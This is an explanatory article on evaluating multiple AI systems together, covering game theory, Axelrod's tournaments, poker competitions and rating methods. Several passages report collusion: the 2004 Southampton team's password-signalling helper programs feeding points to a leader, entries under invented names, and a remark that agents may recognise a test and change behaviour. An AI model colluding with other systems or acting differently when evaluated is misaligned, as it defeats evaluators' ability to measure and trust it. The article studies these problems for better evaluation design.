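# Competition and collaboration among multiple AI systems in evaluation exercises

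## How exercises with several AI systems are set up

Most tests of artificial intelligence examine one system at a time, but in some, two or more systems interact or work on a shared task, and evaluators study the results. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple exercise of this kind with language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Two models each received a copy of a six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, and only the two copies together showed the full maze. The models had to find a route from start to goal by talking to each other, and both had to agree on each move before either could make it. Nearly all of the 32 models in the study did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone.

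A test of one model would have missed that. A model can solve mazes well and still tell its partner about a wall at (1, 2) without adding which number is the row. If the partner reads the numbers in the opposite order, the two are planning on different maps, though neither has made a mistake that a solo test would catch. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, objected that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, in *New Memo*, was still calling for evaluations of how agents behave around other systems. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal.)

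An evaluator can test a single model's knowledge of Git, the tool programmers use to share code, and measure how well it codes by itself. The LessWrong *survey of multi agent llm evaluations* notes that it is unclear whether such scores are a good guide to how a team of agents would perform on a large software project. Testing the team is harder because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to a different outcome on every run. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this is why existing benchmarks mostly use simplified simulations.

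### Systems that meet and systems that do not

Evaluators bring systems together in three main ways. One is to have them compete in a tournament or a standing arena. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a live arena for language-model agents to which 76 teams submitted 944 entrants. Such a contest produces a ranking and often a rating, a number estimated from past results and used to predict how often one entrant will beat another. The ranking applies only to the entrants who took part, and may change with a different set of entrants.

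Exercises can also combine systems on one task, as in the maze. The main question is then whether the group does better or worse than a member would alone. Some designers assign roles, so that one agent writes a program and another criticises it, while other designers let the agents divide the work themselves.

Researchers can also leave several systems in a shared environment, such as a simulated town, and watch what they do. The agents may have separate tasks or no set goal, and there may be no score. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) place this work closer to ethnography than to benchmarking. They add that the boundary is loose, since agents with fixed roles regularly do things nobody designed them to do.

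Most AI leaderboards fall outside these designs because each system goes through the same questions or games separately and the organisers then sort the scores. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), for instance, compares methods for ranking agents efficiently over many tasks, with Atari video games as one source of data. Websites where a person picks the better of two chatbots' answers look more like a contest, but the chatbots don't interact there either. A useful test for interaction is whether one system would have behaved differently if the other had been absent. Two trading programs affect each other if their orders move a common price, but not if they run on the same recorded prices.

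### Three kinds of game

Whether an action counts as cooperation depends on who gains from it, so evaluators use terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes every such situation by its players, their strategies, their payoffs and the information they have. The payoffs determine the kind of game. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

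In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Matching pennies is one of the smallest examples. Two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

An opponent can beat any choice it predicts, so the players do best to randomise. If Row shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Column can answer with tails every time and win an average of 0.2 points a round. If Row shows heads 50 per cent of the time, Column has nothing to exploit. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) shows that, for this table, the players are in a Nash equilibrium when both mix evenly. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In two-player zero-sum games, an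 equilibrium strategy also guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Because the players have nothing to gain jointly, everything an evaluator observes in such a game is competition, including the exploitation of an opponent's habits.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that adding a third player usually gives two of the three some opportunity to work together, if only against the one left over. Cooperation that harms a third party or defeats the purpose of the exercise is collusion, and evaluators count it as a failure.

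In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward, so no player gains by working against the others. Game theorists call the following example Hi-lo.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Option B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, since even at 1, 1 a player who switches alone drops to 0. The equilibrium concept therefore does not single out the better outcome, a weakness that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses this table to illustrate. Sensible players who can see the payoffs would presumably still choose the outcome that pays 10. If both matches paid 10, the payoffs would give players no basis for choosing between them, as when drivers must all keep left or all keep right.

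In a common-interest game, agents cooperate by choosing actions that fit together, and the natural measure of cooperation is how close their joint reward comes to the best attainable. If their interests are identical, there is no competition to observe. Hammond and colleagues contrast teammates who win a prize together or not at all with two agents who each want a prize that only one can have. The second pair are rivals whose goals are symmetric but not identical.

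Mixed-motive games cover the large territory in between, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the encyclopedia's payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

To defect is to choose the action that serves oneself at the others' expense. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 2 instead of 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 2 when both could have had 3. A mixed-motive game like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if nobody cooperates, is called a social dilemma. An evaluator can observe both cooperation and competition in such a game, even in the same player from one round to the next.

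The kind of game limits what evaluators can learn from a failure to cooperate. No player in a common-interest game ever has a reason to defect, so van Duijn and colleagues treat any failure to cooperate there as a lack of ability. But a shared reward makes it hard to separate one agent's contribution from its partner's, and so to tell which agent lacked the ability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this difficulty as credit assignment. In a mixed-motive game, an agent that fails to cooperate may have been unable to coordinate, or it may have understood the situation and preferred its own gain.

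Success in a mixed-motive game is also ambiguous. An agent that is bad at pursuing any goal may "cooperate" without strategic intent, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that this could falsely reassure evaluators. Evaluators can partly address this by running the same agents through a common-interest version of the task. If the agents succeed at that version, inability is a less likely explanation for their behavior when their interests diverge.

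### What the designer decides

Designers first choose the entrants, and this choice affects the rankings. An agent that excels at punishing blunders will rank higher in a weak field and may rank lower in a strong one. Scores from different months are also hard to compare when the entrants change, so the MINDGAMES organisers supply a fixed reference set of opponents for offline testing. In a game that favours one side, an agent's score depends partly on which side it played, so the results may reflect how sides were assigned unless the designer rotates them.

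Next, the designer pairs agents with copies of themselves (self-play) or with independently made partners (cross-play). *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate average scores for both in cooperative games. The same S agents are listed down the side and along the top of a table, and each cell holds the score for that pairing. The mean of the S diagonal entries is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other S(S − 1) entries is the average cross-play score. A large gap between the two means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions that unfamiliar partners do not share.

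The game hi-lo shows an extreme gap between results from self-play and results from mixed pairs. Players earn 10 if both pick option A, 1 if both pick option B, and 0 if their choices differ. Suppose one program always picks A and another always picks B. Paired with copies of themselves, they earn 10 and 1, an average of 5.5. Paired with each other, they earn 0, regardless of which program plays which role. An evaluator who ran only self-play would see both programs match every time and miss this failure.

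Researchers differ over how independent a partner has to be. For programs that learn by trial and error, a second training run from a different random start is often enough. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, called this a convenient proxy, reasoning that agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are unlikely to work with anyone else. In language-model studies such as *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), cross-play means a team that mixes different models. Self-play has a different use in competitive games, where *SocialGym* (2026) uses it to find out which side a model plays better, although the result also reflects any advantage the game gives one side.

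Communication between agents matters more in some games than in others. When agents have identical interests, one can announce its move and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, agents can make promises that no one can enforce, which game theorists call cheap talk. Competitors can use communication to collude. The message format also matters. Davidson and colleagues did not prescribe one, and requiring agents to use a coordinate system would have removed much of the difficulty they wanted to study.

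Exercises also differ in what the agents know about each other. An agent can reward or punish a partner's conduct in an earlier game only if it can recognise that partner, which anonymity prevents. An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself may expect the copy to choose as it does. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* includes work on such signals of similarity in a research programme on what sustains cooperation. Agents may also work out that they are in a test and behave differently as a result. A textbook game makes the test easier to recognise, because descriptions of the game probably appear in the models' training data.

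The number of rounds matters most in social dilemmas. Players can retaliate only if there is more than one round, and cooperation can then benefit even a selfish player. But if both players know which round is last, they can reason backwards from it. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Designers can prevent this by concealing which round is last. On a joint task, too few turns will make a slow but competent pair look incapable. Small variations in one agent's output cascade through the others' replies, so a handful of runs of the whole exercise may show little more than chance.

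Changing how agents are scored can change the kind of game they play. Hao and colleagues write an agent's payoff in a mixed-motive game as α × (own payoff) + (1 − α) × (team payoff), with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0 for every agent, they all share the same interest, but as α rises, their interests can diverge. A two-agent game becomes zero-sum if each agent is scored only on its lead over the other. The designer also chooses between scoring the outcome and scoring the conduct that led to it. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) recommends reporting group success separately from measures of the path the agents took, because a team can reach its goal through unfair or confused dealings. A win count alone can favour an agent that merely avoids illegal moves while its rivals make them, which is one reason to record errors as well.

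Each language model in an exercise runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a way to act. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the harness. If every entrant uses the same scaffold, the exercise compares how well the models perform in that scaffold. When teams supply their own, the results also depend on their engineering, and a weaker model with a better memory system may beat a stronger one.

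Finally, the designer needs a baseline. For joint tasks, this is usually a solo baseline, the score one system reaches on the same task without partners. Davidson and colleagues used two. In one, a single model saw the whole maze, and in the other, it received both half-maps and had to combine them. Only the second separates the difficulty of working with a partner from the difficulty of combining split information. The solo system should also have a computing budget comparable to the group's. Several agents usually use more computation than one, and that extra computation may produce a gain that looks like teamwork. In a shared environment, the corresponding comparison is a run in which the agents have the same tasks and tools but cannot affect one another.

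## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments between programs, from 1980

The prisoner's dilemma came out of research at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Tournaments between computer programs mostly use these payoffs:

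| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs differ from the encyclopedia's, but the dilemma is the same. The tournaments use the iterated game, in which the same two players meet for many rounds and remember earlier rounds. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

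The best-known program for this game, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. The table shows its moves in five rounds against a program that always defects and five against Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats would normally cooperate in every round, so in the second match Tit for Tat defects by mistake in round 2.

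| Round | Tit for Tat, constant defector | Points | Tit for Tat, Tit for Two Tats | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | defect (mistake), cooperate | 5, 0 |
| 3 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 4 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 5 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
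| Total | | 4, 9 | | 17, 12 |

The constant defector would beat Tit for Tat 204 to 199 over 200 rounds, with its whole lead coming from round 1. Barring mistakes, Tit for Tat can't outscore any opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply, so it finishes level or 5 points behind. But a tournament adds up the points from all matches. If two copies of Tit for Tat and one constant defector each play the other two for 200 rounds, each Tit for Tat collects 600 + 199 = 799 points and the defector collects 204 + 204 = 408.

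Against Tit for Two Tats, the mistake lowers the pair's combined score in only one round. A second copy of Tit for Tat would have retaliated in round 3, the first copy would have retaliated for that in round 4, and the two would have kept alternating at an average of 2.5.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited people to submit programs that would play the game against each other. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament, for which he recruited mainly experts in game theory. Each of the 14 programs they sent played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and had the highest average score.

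Some of the more sophisticated entries lost many points by defecting occasionally for a small gain. Joss played like Tit for Tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. In its match with Tit for Tat, one such defection on move 6 started a run of alternating retaliation, and another on move 25 locked both programs into defecting until the end. Joss won 241 to 236, but each program would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

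Axelrod also found that Tit for Two Tats would have won the tournament. He had mailed it to prospective entrants as a sample program, but nobody entered it.

The second tournament had 62 entrants from six countries, including professors and a ten-year-old hobbyist. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) expl­ains that they could all study the first tournament's results before designing their programs. They also no longer knew which round would be last. Axelrod announced a 0.00346 chance that the game would end after any given move, which makes the median match 200 moves long. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair, without telling the entrants. His report lists only four of the lengths, which are 63, 77, 151 and 308 moves. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues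 (2025) inferred from the average of 151 that the fifth was 156.

Tit for Tat won again. Of the 62 entries, 39 were "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect. Nice programs took all but one of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen. This time someone did enter Tit for Two Tats, and it came 24th. A program called Tester defected on the first move, and if the opponent did not retaliate, it soon began defecting every other move. Because Tester never defected twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats never retaliated, and earned about 1.5 points a round to Tester's 4. Tit for Tat retaliated at once, after which Tester switched to cooperation. Tester finished 46th, because too many programs punished it.

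Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to five properties. It was nice, it retaliated promptly, and it forgave once the opponent cooperated again. It was also not envious, meaning it did not try to beat its opponent, and it was simple enough for other programs to adapt to.

### How much the winner depends on the field

Axelrod knew that a program's score depends on its opponents, and he tested this with an evolutionary simulation. Each entry's share of the next generation was proportional to its score in the current one, so strong programs became more common and weak ones died out. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker entries. Those entries then died out, and Harrington had also died out by generation 1,000. Tit for Tat led throughout. It also won five of six hypothetical tournaments in which Axelrod gave extra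 weight to different kinds of opponent, and came second in the other.

This only partly addresses the worry, because the simulation changed the proportions of the existing programs without introducing new ones, and many entrants had written their programs with Tit for Tat in mind.

The Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives, so Knight and colleagues could rerun the tournament 25,000 times with different random draws. Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of the runs, averaging 2.878 points a round, and a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Axelrod had run the tournament only once, so a different random seed could have given Borufsen's program the win. Champion, which had come second in 1980, fell to twelfth in the rerun. Its code fails to reset a counter between matches. Knight and colleagues corrected this bug for the rerun but could not establish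 whether it had affected the original result.

They then added newer strategies from a public library. Tit for Tat still won in 85 per cent of cases with one addition, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. So it usually wins as long as most opponents come from the original pool, where programs cooperated in about three-quarters of their moves. Even with the original entrants, it fell out of the top ten when each move had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's entrants was Borufsen's, in 16th place.

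Eleven of the fifteen programs above it had learned to play through automated training. Harper, Knight and colleagues trained such programs against more than 170 opponents in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). In the 2025 field, the trained programs cooperated with each other and exploited weaker ones, roughly as Harrington had done, but this field had plenty of weak programs and no later generations. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that, among 195 strategies, the successful ones were slightly envious and adapted to their surroundings. These findings contradict one of Axelrod's five properties and make simplicity look less important than it did in 1980.

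A program's success depends as much on the scoring rule as on the other entrants. Tit for Tat can only draw or lose a match without errors, so it would have no wins if the tournament counted matches won, as a knockout cup does.

### The Southampton entry of 2004

Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised a new contest in 2004 to mark twenty years since Axelrod's book about the tournaments. One league used standard rules, and in another, moves sometimes went wrong. Entrants could submit more than one program. A group at the University of Southampton entered dozens and took the top three places.

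Rogers, Dash and colleagues described their team of programs in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began a match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password. If an ordinary member, or helper, recognised the team's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the helper none. Over 200 rounds, ignoring the opening password moves, the leader scored 1,000 points instead of the 600 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The pair's combined score fell from 1,200 to 1,000, but only the leader had to win. Helpers defected continually against outsiders, which held them to at most 1 point a round.

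If one move in ten goes wrong, two players both complete a seven-move password without error only 23 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁴). To reduce the effect of these errors, the Southampton group used an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, which adds redundant moves so that the receiver can reconstruct a damaged message. The code they used in 2004 could repair one wrong move in seven and raised mutual recognition to 72 per cent. For 2005 they chose a fifteen-move code that could repair three wrong moves and raised recognition to 89 per cent.

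In their simulations, a few helpers were enough to raise a leader's score. A leader with four helpers and 18 independent opponents averaged 2.57 points a round, while an ordinary Tit for Tat in the same field averaged 2.10. The leader played Tit for Tat against programs other than its helpers.

The leading scores in the standard league of 2004 come from two rival entrants, Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*:

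| Place | Program | Entered by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim Trigger | organisers | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | a team from Graz | 100,604 |

Grossman (2004) reported in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* that many other Southampton programs finished at the bottom of the table as "utter failures". The group's size is uncertain. Grossman put it at 60 of the 223 programs, while Slany and Kienreich counted 112 but were not sure that all of them colluded. Nick Jennings, one of the team's leaders, told Grossman that about 20 would have been enough.

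The University of Southampton (2004) itself announced that its agents "collude", and the word is fair even though the team broke no rule. The contest was supposed to find out how well a way of playing does against others. A leader's score mostly measured how many programs its owner had entered to lose to it. The helpers also disturbed the order of the honest entrants. Grim Trigger, which never cooperates again after a single defection, finished seven points ahead of OmegaTitForTat. Slany and Kienreich put this down largely to the helpers, since Grim Trigger gave up on them immediately while OmegaTitForTat, their own program, wasted moves on trying to restore cooperation. (They had an interest in the matter, but OmegaTitForTat later came third in the field of 272 that Knight and colleagues assembled.)

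Limiting the number of entries is the obvious remedy. Slany and Kienreich had tried to enter a team with more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers accepted only one of the clones. They calculated that each additional clone would have earned its master 1,000 points and everyone else 200, so with enough clones the quality of play would hardly matter. In 2005 the organisers capped teams at 20 programs, but teams still won under the cap. A team of Slany and Kienreich's with 20 helpers won the standard league, and Southampton again won the league with errors.

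A separate league in 2005 allowed only one program per team. This rule prevents open teamwork only if the organiser checks who the entrants are. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich had also entered programs under an invented name, apparently without the organisers noticing. An organiser could instead delete a team's helpers and recompute the scores. Cancelling only the matches within the team would not be enough, because the helpers would still have lowered everyone else's scores.

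Deleting them requires knowing which programs they are. Slany and Kienreich found programs at the bottom of the single-entry league that seemed to feed points to the winner. But the same programs also fed points to OmegaTitForTat, which they knew was not colluding. They concluded that ordinary attempts to repair cooperation had probably triggered this behavior in badly designed opponents by accident. They also argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. Checking entrants' identities therefore looks more promising than searching their moves for collusion, though some rating methods can reduce the advantage of duplicated entrants.

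### Extortion

Southampton's leaders depended on helpers. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described programs that can take the larger share from an opponent that is not in on the plan. These extortionate programs look only at the last round and cooperate with a probability that depends on its outcome. With the standard payoffs, one of them cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the opponent has exploited it, 7/26 after it has exploited the opponent, and 0 after mutual defection. Over a long match these numbers enforce a fixed relation between the scores:

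own average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

The 1 is the score each player would get if both always defected, so the extortioner gains three times as much above that level as its opponent does. Against a program that always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 points and its opponent 1.91. An opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much.

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each one's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so each earns 1 point a round. Tit for Tat, which keeps the two scores practically equal, also brings an extortioner down to 1. If successful programs multiply, as in Axelrod's simulation, an extortioner spreads while it has opponents it can exploit. But the more it spreads, the more often it meets its own copies and earns 1, while cooperators earn 3 from one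 another. Knight and colleagues added strategies of Press and Dyson's general type to Axelrod's second field, and these strategies finished scattered through the ranking. A generous variant, which accepts the larger part of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, came first.

### Language models as entrants

All these programs followed rules that a person had written or training had fixed for this one game. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered general-purpose language models alongside ten classic programs. Six of their seven tournaments began with two copies of each entrant, 24 in all. In each of five phases, every copy played every other copy, and then the number of copies of each entrant changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average. For every move, the models received the payoffs, the history of the match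 and the chance that the match would end after that round.

That chance determines whether cooperation is worthwhile. The table below gives the expected total from cooperating throughout with Tit for Tat, and from the best attempt to exploit it (ignoring a cap of 30 rounds). It also gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Chance of ending | Cooperate with Tit for Tat | Exploit it | Gemini: cooperation, final copies | GPT-4o mini: cooperation, final copies |
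|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 26.3 | 85%, 2 | 88%, 3 |
| 25% | 12 | 11.4 | 77%, 2 | 87%, 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2%, 16 | 96%, 0 |

At 75 per cent, where exploitation is rewarded, Gemini defected almost every time and took over two-thirds of the population. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out after two phases. In another tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros set both models against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), a random player and a program that estimated its opponent's strategy, starting with four copies of each. Claude was the most forgiving, returning to cooperation 63 per cent of the time after being exploited, against 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini. Claude finished with five copies, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three.

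Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret these results as evidence that the models have lasting strategic styles and reason about the game. Gemini's written explanations mentioned the time horizon in nearly every sampled move of the 75 per cent tournament. But defecting in a very short prisoner's dilemma is also the textbook answer, and a model that recalled it would have played the same way. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small populations in which a few early matches can decide who survives. The models are also several generations old, so the results provide little evidence of how their makers' current models would play.

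Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether rivalry between groups makes agents more cooperative, as a theory about human evolution holds. They called the moves "action a" and "action b" to guard against recall. Six copies of one model formed two teams of three and played under three conditions, with five repetitions of each. In the first, every agent played every other agent for an individual score. In the second, agents played only the rival team, for their team's total. In the third, the combined condition, agents played everyone, including teammates, and were told to seek both the highest team score and the highest personal score. The three models tested were small open models from spring 2025, and the table gives the share of moves in which they cooperated.

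| Model | Individual play | Rival team only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, the combination raised cooperation well above its level under either condition alone, mainly through matches between teammates. The team goal may explain this without any rivalry. Two teammates who both cooperate earn their team 6 points, against 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent trying to maximize its team's total therefore always does best by cooperating with a teammate, whether or not there is another team to beat. Tonini and Galke did not test a team goal without a rival team.

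In the first round, when agents did not know whom they faced, cooperation rose from 0.27 in individual play to 0.39 in the combined condition for Qwen3, and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Phi-4. This is better evidence that the effect extends beyond known teammates, but two of each agent's five possible opponents were on its own team, which gave it more reason to cooperate with a stranger. Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals, which is hard to explain as team spirit. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play, so it may have cooperated because it did not understand the game.

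## Ranking the contestants, from poker leagues to game-theoretic ratings

Axelrod ranked programs by total points, so a program could rise by exploiting weak opponents as well as by playing well against strong ones. The organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, tried to separate these abilities by naming two winners in many events, one for total winnings and one for surviving the repeated elimination of the weakest program.

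The programs played Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on two private cards each and up to five shared ones. With two players the game is zero-sum, since every chip one wins comes from the other. Luck in the deal can hide small differences in skill, so the organisers used duplicate play, in which each deal is also played with the players' cards swapped. In an example from *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), Alice holds an ace and a king against Bob's seven and two, and they also play the deal with Bob holding the ace and king. Alice's score is what she won beyond what Bob won with the same cards. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that the organisers of the first contest reset the programs after every match of 1,000 hands, so no program could recognise a repeated deal.

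Duplicate dealing helps only if different matches use different cards. In 2016, a mistake with random seeds caused all the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs to use the same sequence of cards. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, told entrants that this left an effective sample size of about two. He ran new matches and corrected the results.

### Two winners at poker

Under the elimination rule, the program with the lowest average winnings leaves. The organisers then ignore everything the others won from it, recompute the averages, and repeat the process until one program remains. The no-limit event of 2008, in which players could bet any number of their chips, shows how far apart the two rules can be. Each pair of programs played 100,000 hands. The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) gives these average winnings, in small bets per hand:

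| Program | All four programs | Without Ballarat | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | 1.378 | −0.618 | |
| BluffBot 3.0 | 1.023 | 0.251 | −0.109 |
| Hyperborean08 | 0.954 | 0.367 | 0.109 |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | | |

Tartanian2 lost to both of the other top-three contestants but had the highest total because it won 5.371 per hand from Ballarat, more than twice what either of them took from Ballarat. Ranking by elimination reversed the order of the top three.

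AAAI, which hosted the contest, had described the aims in 2007 as robustness, meaning the ability to beat any opponent head-to-head, and learning to take more money from weaker opponents. Nash equilibrium strategies suit the first aim because, in two-player poker with alternating seats, they at least break even on average against anyone. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) points out that this guarantee disappears with a third player. An equilibrium strategy is also not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so it wins less money than it could from weak entries.

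In 2012 the University of Alberta's program Hyperborean lost no no-limit matches and won the elimination event. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, by a member of the Alberta team, reports that it came second on total winnings because Rod Byrnes's program Little.Rock had taken more chips from the weaker entries. Teams also built programs for a particular rule. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Alberta team modified its two-player programs for events decided by total winnings, hoping to take more from weak players. Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010) reports that in 2010 the elimination and total-winnings rules produced different winners in both two-player games.

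Elimination would probably have weakened the 2004 Southampton entry as well. Its losing helpers would have left early, removing the points they had given the leader, and nobody would have had to prove collusion. But the rule discards most of the data, and a narrow result about who leaves next can change everything that follows.

### Turning results into a rating

Both poker rules produce an order, but neither says how often one program should beat another. A rating does. Arpad Elo devised the best-known system for chess players. If two players have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the predicted probability that i beats j is

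P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Under the Elo system, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64 per cent. A lead of 200 points raises this to 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 to 91 per cent. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, and ratings from two separate leaderboards are not comparable.

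After each game, Elo's method changes a player's rating by K × (result − predicted probability), where a win counts as 1 and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, uses the same curve in another form. It gives each entrant a positive strength γ, and

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

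Setting R = 400 × log₁₀ γ turns the Elo formula into the Bradley-Terry formula. Evaluators usually fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once. This suits programs because, unlike chess players, they can stay the same between games.

When more than two players finish in an order, evaluators can use the Plackett-Luce model. It fills the places from the top, and each player's chance of taking the next place is its share of the strength still unplaced. For three players,

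P(a first, b second, c third) = γₐ/(γₐ + γ_b + γ_c) × γ_b/(γ_b + γ_c)

If contestants a, b and c have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the Plackett–Luce model gives a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or one third, that they finish in that order. Agent Island, an elimination game between language models, uses this model to score players. The model assumes that the odds of a finishing ahead of b stay the same whoever else is playing, which is doubtful in a game where c can form an alliance with a or b.

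### Cycles and copies

All of these formulas give each entrant one number, but single numbers cannot describe a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. Then suppose a second copy of C enters, evenly matched with the original.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average with a second C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 90% | 10% | 50% | 37% |
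| B | 10% | | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| C | 90% | 10% | | 50% | 50% |

Nobody's play has changed, but B now leads because the opponent it beats appears twice. Elo ratings have the same problem. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that, if all pairs play equally often, the ratings settle where each entrant's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. For the four entrants here, that puts B about 144 points above A and predicts that B will beat A 70 per cent of the time, though B actually loses 90 per cent of their games.

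Such non-transitive results occur in practice. In data that Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed, one version of the Go program AlphaGo beat another 70 per cent of the time, the second beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60 per cent of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The 2006 poker contest also produced a cycle. BluffBot won money from Monash BPP, Monash BPP won a great deal from Teddy, and Teddy won money from BluffBot, all by margins well beyond chance.

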